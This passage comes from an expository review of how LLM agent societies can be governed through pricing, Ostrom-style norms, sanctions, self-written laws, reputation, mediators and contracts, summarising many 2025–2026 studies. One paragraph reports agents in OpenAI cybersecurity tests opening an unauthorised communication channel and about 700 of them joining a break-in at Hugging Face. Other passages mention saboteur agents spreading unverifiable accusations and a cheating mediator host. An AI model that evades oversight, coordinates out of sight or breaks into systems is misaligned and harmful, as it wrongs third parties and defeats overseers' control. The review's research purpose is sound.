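In the queue example, a rising charge drives out the least valuable requests first, so the load falls gradually. Groups of identical agents may not respond as gradually. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports 72 simulations in which 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0, which stood for the behaviour an operator wants, paid a bonus. A competing reward was highest at position 12, and agents earned a small reward for staying close to their neighbours. Before the runs, Qian publicly registered a prediction that the average position would shift smoothly as the two incentives changed.

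The groups bunched together in every run, so the smooth law never applied. In the three conditions where the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, all 20 agents chose position 0 in every measured round of all eight runs. In the other six conditions, the agents usually gathered at or near position 12. With a bonus of 6 against a competing reward of 8.4, seven groups ended near position 12 and one ended almost exactly at position 0. All eight groups had the same setup, so chance events early in the run must have made the difference.

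In a follow-up that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 didn't bring the groups to position 0. Lowering the scale of the competing reward by 0.5 moved all eight groups there, but this was a much larger change because it cut the highest competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4.

A charge slightly below the threshold may change nothing, while one slightly above it may empty the operator's service. This was more likely in the experiment than it would be in a real market, because every agent was the same model with the same payoffs and a reason to stay near the others. Agents whose users have different needs should leave at different prices. But if most of them run on the same model with similar instructions, demand could still move in large jumps.

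### Participants who can afford the penalty

A price reflects what someone is willing to pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. Pricing also works only if they want to avoid the cost. In *Congestion-Based Slot Pricing in a Railway Auction Game*, Roungas and Meijer (2026) had experts from Trafikverket, the Swedish rail authority, play a small, a midsize and a large train operator. The price of a track slot rose with the total number the three requested. Whoever asked for the most slots paid 20% extra, and whoever asked for the fewest got 20% off.

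The small operators often requested few slots and took the discount. The large ones often kept requesting many despite the penalty, sometimes after losing money in a round. The expert playing the large operator explained afterwards that he would accept a small loss to remain the market leader and keep competitors away from the good slots. The game had only two sessions and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this would be, but it does show one way a penalty can fail.

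A congestion price can help a large participant hurt its rivals. In the spreadsheet prototype of the game, every additional request raised the price of all slots by 5%. With nine slots requested in total, one more request from the large company would raise the price per slot from 22,162 to 23,270 kronor. Its competitors, who hold five slots between them, would pay about 5,500 kronor more in total. A corrective charge is meant to discourage requests that harm others in this way, but a dominant firm may make a request in order to cause that harm.

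Markets can also make budgets more unequal over time. In another part of Qian's study, three agents, some better informed about the outcome than others, bet against one another for 40 rounds. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. If such agents then bid for computing capacity with their winnings, Kelly's scheme could give nearly all the capacity to one of them.

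An operator could issue every principal the same number of credits and accept only those as payment. This would separate access from wealth but bring back the Sybil problem. A guaranteed minimum for each user has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Setting the price

An operator that keeps the revenue has a conflict of interest, since it can earn more by letting capacity run short. It can also cheat in an auction. In the second-price example, a secret fake bid of $9.99 would raise the winner's payment from $7 to $9.99, and the winner couldn't tell. Lovén and colleagues list the operator's credibility among the properties VCG does not guarantee. Ethereum reduces both problems by publishing its formula and destroying the base fee. A private company is unlikely to give up its revenue, but it could publish its pricing rule and let outsiders audit the bids.

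Even an honest operator can charge only for harm that it can estimate, and near capacity a small error in estimating load can make the charge far too low. If the operator believes the load on the queue is 90 when it is really 99, it will charge 0.9 cents for a request that costs others 99 cents. Harm outside its own system is even harder to estimate. An operator selling model access can measure the queue for its processors, but it may never see the database that its customers' agents are overloading. When nobody can estimate the damage, it may be more practical to set a target for total use and raise the price until agents meet it, although the damage will continue if the target is too high.

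Prices could help with short-sighted agents, because a charge turns a later loss into an immediate one. The agents that drained the energy reserve did have to pay for expensive grid power, but mostly once the reserve was already low. A charge on every withdrawal, starting on the first night, would have come before the damage, though nobody has tested this in that simulation. In the bidding game, agents told to ignore the future still responded correctly to the current price, which gives some reason to think such a charge could work.

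They did so because their instructions were to maximise profit after paying for their bids. An agent told only to finish a task quickly, for a principal who sees the bill at the end of the month, has no such reason to economise. The charge will affect what that agent does only if its developer gives it a budget or makes cost part of its goal.

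## Norms, self-made rules and sanctions

Rate limits and prices need an operator who can block requests or send a bill. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and it can work without an operator because the participants uphold it themselves. Suppose the 100 assistants at the shared API settle on one request a second each. Each assistant holds back because it expects most of the others to do so. If one sends ten a second, the others notice and respond, perhaps by refusing to share saved results with it. If the assistants stop expecting restraint, can't see a breach, or see it and do nothing, each one again does better by sending more requests, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

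Some human communities have run forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for centuries under rules they made themselves. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that some users of a commons spend time working out rules and follow them as long as they believe most others do. They also check on one another and punish rule-breakers at their own expense. A theory that assumes everyone maximises short-term gain does not predict any of this behaviour.

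### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the long-lived commons shared, but found none. She did find more general similarities, which she published in 1990 as eight design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 cases. A case supports a principle if the commons met it and succeeded, or didn't meet it and failed. The middle column shows how many cases support each principle for every case that contradicts it. The last column is a separate judgement about agents, since all the cases concern human communities.

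| Principle | Supporting cases per contrary case | Can software agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | 5.3 (users), 2.2 (resource) | Only if someone can trace each agent to a principal |
| Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions | 5.0 and 10.0 | Yes, where the service meters use |
| A say in the rules for most users | 2.8 | Yes, if each principal gets one vote however many agents it runs |
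| Monitoring, by monitors who answer to the users | 3.8 (monitoring), 11.7 (answering to users) | Partly: logs are cheap, but often only the operator can read them |
| Graduated sanctions, mild at first | 2.3 | Easy to program, but offenders must not be able to return under new names |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 3.2 | Yes, if both sides trust the records |
| Freedom from outside interference in making rules | 2.2 | Only if the platform operator and the principals allow it |
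| Nested layers of organisation in large systems | 2.0 | Yes: sub-agents, companies and platforms already form layers |

The best-supported principle is that monitors should answer to the users. Of 28 commons whose monitors did, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten whose monitors did not. At the shared API, this would mean letting the principals, or an auditor they choose, inspect the operator's logs. A clearly defined set of users matters too, since only two of the 24 commons without one succeeded.

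These are correlations, and causation can run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 forests in India where the forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards only once a forest was already in poor condition.

The principles that depend on identity are the hardest to apply to agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that people can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing names, which weakens reputations and sanctions. He therefore proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* similarly calls for standard agent IDs.

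The mild first penalty puzzled Ostrom, because in many commons it is too small to deter anyone. She concluded that it works mainly as information, showing both the offender and everyone else that breaches get noticed. A mild start also protects those who break a rule by accident. In the earlier example, 95 honest agents accidentally break one promise in ten and five defectors break half. If each agent makes ten promises, expelling agents at the first broken promise would remove about 62 honest agents and the five defectors. Waiting until the fourth would remove about one honest agent and four defectors. But a defector that can return under a new name could break three promises, drop the name and start again.

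### Who pays for punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in experiments published in 2000 and 2002 that people will pay to punish free riders. Participants decided how much money to put into a pot that benefited their whole group. Without punishment, contributions fell over time. When participants could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, many did, and contributions rose. This happened even when the groups changed every round, so punishers could not profit from the offender's better behaviour later.

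Purely self-interested players would leave punishment to others, because the punisher gives up resources while the whole group benefits. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. In the paper's game, each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. The table applies that ratio to the forest game, with one greedy agent among restrained ones. All figures are long-run amounts per round.

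| Group size | What the greedy agent gains | Cost of cancelling that gain | What each restrained agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.70 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 1.93 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

In a group of five, a restrained agent could sensibly punish alone, although it would prefer another agent to do it. In a group of 64, it would give up 0.64 to recover 0.03. The 63 restrained agents together lose 2.06, so punishment is still worthwhile for the group, but only if they split the 0.64.

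Some long-lasting commons pay their monitors from a shared fund. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian irrigation system in which farmers water one section at a time, so everyone can see who takes what and monitoring takes almost no effort. Agents could pay a small fee per request to fund a monitor, or agree on software that applies penalties automatically.

### When language models can punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. With another 20 tokens available for sanctions, each agent would have 52 tokens before any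 sanctions if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if no one contributed. The agents' names changed every round, so none could build a reputation. The first row shows results for people in the 2006 experiment that the game was based on.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 | – |
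| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The two lowest contributors in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. It avoided sanctions 72% of the time by choosing the group that had none. One of its explanations was that contributing nothing was best where nobody could enforce cooperation. Sanctions do little to restrain agents that can opt out of them, which is one reason Ostrom's boundaries matter.

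Punishment can also waste much of what cooperation produces. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost seven tokens less per round. Based on contributions alone, it would have earned about 48.9 tokens. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss must come from punishment. Each token an agent spends on punishment is lost and also destroys three of the target's tokens.

The danger grows if the target retaliates. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that punishments can cascade and that groups may fail to repair cooperation afterwards. It argues that sanctions must be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. A poster by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for the same paper collects patterns that shape cooperation in law,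 economics, computer networking, anthropology and community life. This is a research agenda and does not yet show which of these patterns work among agents.

### How agents arrive at a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents make their own rules, whereas researchers supplied the rules in the experiments so far. The agents shared a fishery but did not know the formula linking their actions to their payoffs. Each round, they chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They then saw how others were doing, and proposed and voted on a norm in plain English. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

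The researchers then removed parts of this process for three of the models. On average, groups that voted on a norm but couldn't learn from more successful peers lasted 27.1 rounds. Groups that could learn from peers but had no common norm lasted 17.6, and groups with neither lasted 16.2. Agents that imitate whoever is doing best may copy someone who is overfishing, as happened with selfish strategies among the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study. For groups that started with selfish norms, voting sometimes worked better without imitation. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

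The experiments with language models don't isolate the effect of punishment. Gupta and colleagues tested that effect with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation declined rapidly once the researchers switched punishment off.

An agent's prompt can also shape what it expects of others. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to GovSim prompts about whether the agents liked, trusted or listened to one another. In groups of three, friendly relations gave clearly better results than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, but friendly statements were not reliably better than no statement. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama often improved, and two other models sometimes did worse.

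Friendly statements usually made the group's answers to factual questions less accurate, and in some settings agreement rose even as accuracy fell. Such cues are also hard to use between competing principals, because a principal can't write a friendly attitude into a rival's prompt.

### Agents that write their own laws

The most direct test of letting agents make their own rules is GovSim-SelfGovern, which Gregory Rehm built for *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Five copies of a model fish from a shared lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest, the agents talk and can propose laws written in Python. Software tests each law on a copy of the simulated world and returns invalid ones for correction. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate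 effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it. Laws can cap catches, confiscate excess fish, move savings into or out of a common treasury, or expel members.

Rehm ran eight models five times each in three versions of the lake. The ample lake can yield 50 fish a round, more than the 35 that five agents need. The second lake shrinks until the supply over the whole game just meets their needs. The third shrinks until it yields 28 a round, enough for four agents. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents do not count as starved.

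| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too few, extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Too few, treasury of 100 fish | – | 27.5% |
| Too few, one agent decides alone | – | 15.0% |

The improvement in the lake with ample fish is uncertain. Its p-value is .035, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 3.5% of the time if laws had no effect. But this was one of six tests, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also accounts for four of the nine successful runs that laws added overall. It went from no successes to four out of five. With scarce fish, laws made no significant difference.

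In the poorest lake, the agents proposed laws that could have saved the group but voted them down. Across all three lakes, they passed 35.4% of proposed catch caps but only 1.6% of proposed expulsions whose listed effects named a member. Those expulsions made up 16.9% of all proposals and were the third most common kind.

The agents were reluctant to expel a member that had done nothing wrong. In separate test votes, Rehm told some voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions. Telling voters about this requirement reduced support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the expelled agent would not survive reduced it by only 10.

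The treasury made the choice easier because it held enough to cover a shortfall of seven fish a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 successful runs with a treasury kept all five members, while all 11 successful runs with extended reasoning involved a smaller group. Reasoning therefore helped these agents, unlike those in Guzman Piedrahita's game, so more reasoning does not always make agents cooperate less.

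### Whether self-made rules can hold

Norms can fail when defectors out-compete those who cooperate, as happened in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. But the fisheries and irrigation systems that Ostrom studied lasted for generations under rules their own users had made.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because long-lived commons rarely depend on voluntary restraint alone. Their members can exclude outsiders, identify rule-breakers and punish them. Willis's players could do none of these, so the evidence that restraint fails without such protections doesn't show that self-made rules fail when users can enforce them.

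Whether agents can enforce such rules depends on where they operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, shared environments in which several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. If 20 companies' agents share a data service under a contract, the companies know who the members are, can pay for an auditor and can suspend an offender. Most of Ostrom's principles look achievable there. On the open internet, a norm also has to restrain strangers who never agreed to it and whom other users can't expel. One such norm is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to list the pages crawlers should leave alone.

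GovSim-SelfGovern can't show whether agents would obey their own laws, because the simulation enforced every law automatically. In a real deployment, someone would have to run the code and be able to deny service to an agent that ignored it. All the agents also used the same model, and none had a separate principal urging it to find loopholes.

Human communities also often have strong social ties. Cox and colleagues report the argument that such ties may make sanctions unnecessary, as in a Zimbabwean district where people preferred to spend time negotiating agreement over water. Agents that meet for a few seconds on behalf of strangers have no such ties. Among agents, self-made rules look most promising in small, closed groups with stable identities.

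### Harmful norms that last

Punishment can sustain a bad norm as well as a good one. If the agents punish every breach heavily enough, no agent gains by breaking the norm alone, even if all would be better off without it. The assistants using the API might keep to one request a second long after the operator has doubled its capacity, because any assistant that sped up would lose access to the others' saved results.

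Agents can also restrain themselves too much. In the version of Gupta and colleagues' fishery where fish grew back quickly, smaller models that started with altruistic norms sometimes caught too little and starved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious norms and typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever norm they started with. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its target and often reached the 50-round limit.

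Written laws can hide harm that appears only later. Voters in GovSim-SelfGovern saw what a law would do immediately but not what it would do in a future crisis. Rehm took a real law that limited catches in an emergency and then expelled anyone who still couldn't get enough fish. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the list of effects named an agent that the law would expel at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two thirds of those who saw the summary mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. In another case, a law's description specified a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been active.

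Testing each proposal against a simulated shortage would reveal some of these effects before the vote. Laws could also expire unless the agents renewed them, since the members who benefit from a bad rule may otherwise be able to keep it in place. Ostrom describes commons in which a local elite made most of the decisions, and expects the rules there to favour that elite. She also notes that groups without official recognition often need unanimity to change their rules, because a dissatisfied member could otherwise appeal to the authorities. When unanimity is required, a single member who benefits from a bad rule can block reform.

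A norm can also serve the agents but harm everyone else. Törnberg recounts how about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised communication channel in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. Giving those agents more say in their own rules would not have protected Hugging Face. Törnberg would let agents decide how to pursue a task but leave people in charge of the group's goals and the risks it may take.

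## Reputation, mediators and contracts

When a norm is broken, someone has to notice and then choose to respond. Game theory offers four ways to settle more of this in advance: repeating the game, letting new partners see a player's record, handing decisions to a mediator, and signing a contract. Each changes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

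### When players meet again

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players will meet again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Counting the current round, they can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

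2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds whenever δ is at least one half. With an 80% chance of another round, for example, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

Cooperation can last only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because neither can be punished later. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

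Reputation extends this to players who keep changing partners. The arithmetic is the same if every new partner can see a player's record and refuses to cooperate with a past defector. But if the record lists only actions, partners can punish the wrong player. Suppose A defects against B because B cheated someone else. A's next partner sees only that A defected and will defect against A, so A would have done better to cooperate with B. The record therefore needs to show whom A was facing, so that defecting against a known cheat doesn't count against A.

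### Delegating or signing

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it. It announces beforehand that it will cooperate for all the players if everyone delegates, and otherwise defect for those who did. The table shows player A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

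Agent A gets at least as much by delegating to the mediator as by defecting, whatever agent B does, and it gets more if B also delegates. For the shared API, the mediator could be a scheduling service that spaces out its clients' requests if every assistant uses it, and otherwise sends them as fast as it can.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign a contract requiring a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

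| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. The payment works like the fine considered earlier, except that the players agree to it themselves and the victim receives the money.

### Testing the four devices on language models

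*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, compared all four devices. The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired it with every combination of partners.

The models played four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above. In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. The seller with the lower price received that price plus 2, and the other received the lower price minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut the other. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to entrust more money to a partner, who chose whether to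 share the returns.

In the repetition and reputation tests, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the mediator and contract tests, every agent proposed a design and the group voted for one to apply, but a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma and public goods columns show the study's average payoffs converted to that scale.

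| Device | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

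Without a device such as reputation, a mediator or a contract, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most games.

GPT-4o also lowered the average for mediators, scoring 0.24 while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. It sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Stronger models might therefore score higher than the 0.70 average with a mediator.

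Contracts led to some large transfers between players, which the average doesn't show. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude's results varied widely between runs, so a few lopsided contracts could explain its low average, but a principal whose agent signed one would still have lost.

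Reputation did worst, and in ways the theory doesn't predict. More information about earlier partners lowered cooperation, although in principle it lets players tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% cut the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, though it should have helped. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

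### Why a possible equilibrium may not happen

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in theory, all four devices can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, as both players prefer 2 each to 1 each, then each device allows an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller records. The equilibrium is "subgame perfect", which means that the players' threats are credible because the others would want to carry out the punishment if someone defected. In the proof, everyone cooperates until somebody deviates, and then the group returns to the old equilibrium.

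The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under every device. A player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that will always defect, by being the only one to delegate, or by accepting a contract the other player will reject. The agents also have to propose a suitable mediator or contract. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium, and the share was about 22% lower in the other two games. The vote helped because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

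Repetition shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose that each player picks one of two plans, either to cooperate until the other defects or to defect always, and that there is an 80% chance of another round. The expected totals are:

| | B cooperates until A defects | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until B defects** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each player now does best by matching the other. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter wants to exploit a willing partner, but each risks being the only one to turn up for the stag. A mediator removes this risk because a player that delegates alone does no worse than a defector. A signed contract compensates a lone cooperator. This may be why mediators and contracts did better than repetition and reputation,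 though the experiments did not test this explanation.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran an ordinary stag hunt, in which players got 5 each if both hunted the stag, and the ranking of the devices almost reversed. The average payoff was 3.67 with no device, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.79 with repetition. The two forms of reputation did best, at 4.96 and 4.89. A player mainly needs to know whether its partner will hunt the stag too, and the partner's record gives some evidence of that. Contracts required negotiations, which the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, seemed to handle badly. When agents only need reassurance about one another, an operator may get more from publishing their records than from drafting contracts.

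### Why selection helped here and hurt elsewhere

The last column of the results table shows the outcome of a 1,000-step competition in which models that earned more became more common and those that earned less became rarer. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the population ended up cooperating almost completely. Willis and colleagues also let successful strategies spread, but their groups of 64 ended with welfare efficiency of only 4% to 23%.

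These results are compatible because selection spreads the behaviour that earns the most, and the two studies rewarded different behaviour. Willis and colleagues gave their players no way to bind or single out a defector, so selfish behaviour earned more in large groups. When Tewolde and colleagues removed their devices, selection lowered their result too, from 0.07 to 0.02. With a device, models that reliably cooperated earned more than those that defected or failed to delegate, so cooperation spread.

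Group size is another difference, since Tewolde and colleagues used groups of two or three. Repetition and mediators did much worse with three players than with two, and larger groups are harder still. If each player independently delegates 99% of the time, all players delegate in 97% of rounds in a group of three, but in only 53% in a group of 64. A mediator that cooperated once 60 of the 64 had delegated would still work after a few lapses, but some agents could then profit by not delegating. Permanent retaliation is just as fragile as requiring everyone to delegate, because one accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole group.

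Contracts work better in large groups, at least in theory. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, a player gains less than 1 by keeping its unit, however large the group is, so a penalty of 1 would always be enough to deter it. But in a group of 64, an agent that refused to sign while the others did could keep its unit and still collect a share of theirs.

The third difference is that enforcement was free and perfect in Tewolde and colleagues' study, where software carried out every mediator's decision and every payment. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

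### Contracts in less tidy settings

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar devices in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added 16 programmed cheats over the course of the run, bringing the total to 34 traders. The table shows the average honest agent's total gain over 200 rounds.

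| Device | Gain |
|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and replace partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating penalties | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 852 |
| Punishment at the punisher's own cost | 685 |

Contracts, the best device in the earlier experiments, did slightly worse here than no device. The agents drew up 4,817 of them, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, they broke 708, or 21%, despite a penalty of twice the value of one traded unit. The extra steps also slowed trade, which fell from 12,563 exchanges to 2,717.

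Much of the explanation is probably that the market with "no device" already had two, since every agent kept a record of its dealings with each partner and could warn the others in public. Honest traders could avoid known cheats without signing anything. The mediator offered them extra safety for one extra step and no fee.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small gaps mean little. When they replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs, the first version of the saboteurs accidentally raised honest agents' gains by 14%. That is twice the gap between contracts and no device, and about half of the mediator's 29% lead. The most effective saboteurs cut gains by 13.3%. They sent private messages that mixed true facts about past trades with accusations nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else.

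The form of a contract can matter as much as its terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model cross a small board, paying a chip of the square's colour for each square. Each has plenty of chips in its own colour and none in the other's, so it often needs its partner to pay for a square. Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of their promises to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, so an agent can't safely judge an unfamiliar agent's promise by how other agents have behaved.

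When software turned two agents' agreements into code and carried them out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Agreements in plain English, with another model deciding each turn whether they applied, could make results worse. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with an English one. The two kinds of contract covered about as many squares, but agents with an English contract more often assumed it already met their needs, and so turned down further trades they still had to make.

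### Seeing who defected

All four devices depend on someone finding out who defected. Suppose a referee detects a breach of the contract above with probability q. The expected payment is then 1.5q, which has to be more than 1, so the contract stops working if the referee misses more than a third of defections. Doubling the payment to 3 would allow the referee to miss up to two thirds. But if the referee also wrongly blamed an honest agent in one round out of ten, that agent would lose 0.3 a round on average.

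Reputation systems already in use fall far short of this. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined it on three blockchains up to May and concluded that its ratings can't serve as a signal of trust, because the scores aren't comparable and few are based on an interaction that anyone can verify. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Posting a record costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, so false records are cheap to post, including those from invented customers. The models that made poor use of reputation in the experiments had accurate records, which agents relying on ERC-8004 can't count on.

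A party may also hide the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes giving an agent's provider three days to supply signed logs after a customer files a claim. If the provider supplies none, the system treats the claim as proven, so the provider can't escape a penalty by staying silent.

### Trusting the mediator

The mediator in the payoff table follows its announced rule, but a real one may favour its owner. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this case in *Guardrails Between Agents*. Agents running on Grok 4.20 could steal, fight and set fire to buildings in a simulated town. They belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the software that checked every action.

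With an honest host, no crime took effect. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 false reports it made against innocent agents. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints but never proposed expelling the host's agents, although they could have. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record-keeping system they were testing, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the results are better evidence that a cheating host is dangerous than that a shared record solves the problem.

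Commercial systems face the same problem when they use escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work is done. In one system that *SoK* (2026) reviews, another agent judges the work before the third party releases the payment. A seller could bribe that agent or secretly run it. The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), which has a reference deployment, makes an independent arbiter optional and relies on the seller's own order system to establish whether the seller delivered.

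*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes settling contracts with proofs that a computer can check, so that nobody has to judge the work afterwards. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and puts the fee in escrow. The agent must attach a proof whenever it uses one of the contract's tools. The software rejects a claim for payment made too early, pays once the agent has booked the trip and the family has its visa, and refunds the family if the visa is refused. Both sides must still agree in advance that the tools report accurately and that the clauses protect what they are meant to protect.

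### Collecting the payment and getting agents to join

A contract deters only agents that can pay and that care about paying. Escrow deals with inability to pay by taking the money in advance, which ties it up. If one of the 100 assistants deposited 1.5 for each of the other 99, it would have 148.5 tied up. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of these devices have largely ignored the financial costs the devices create.

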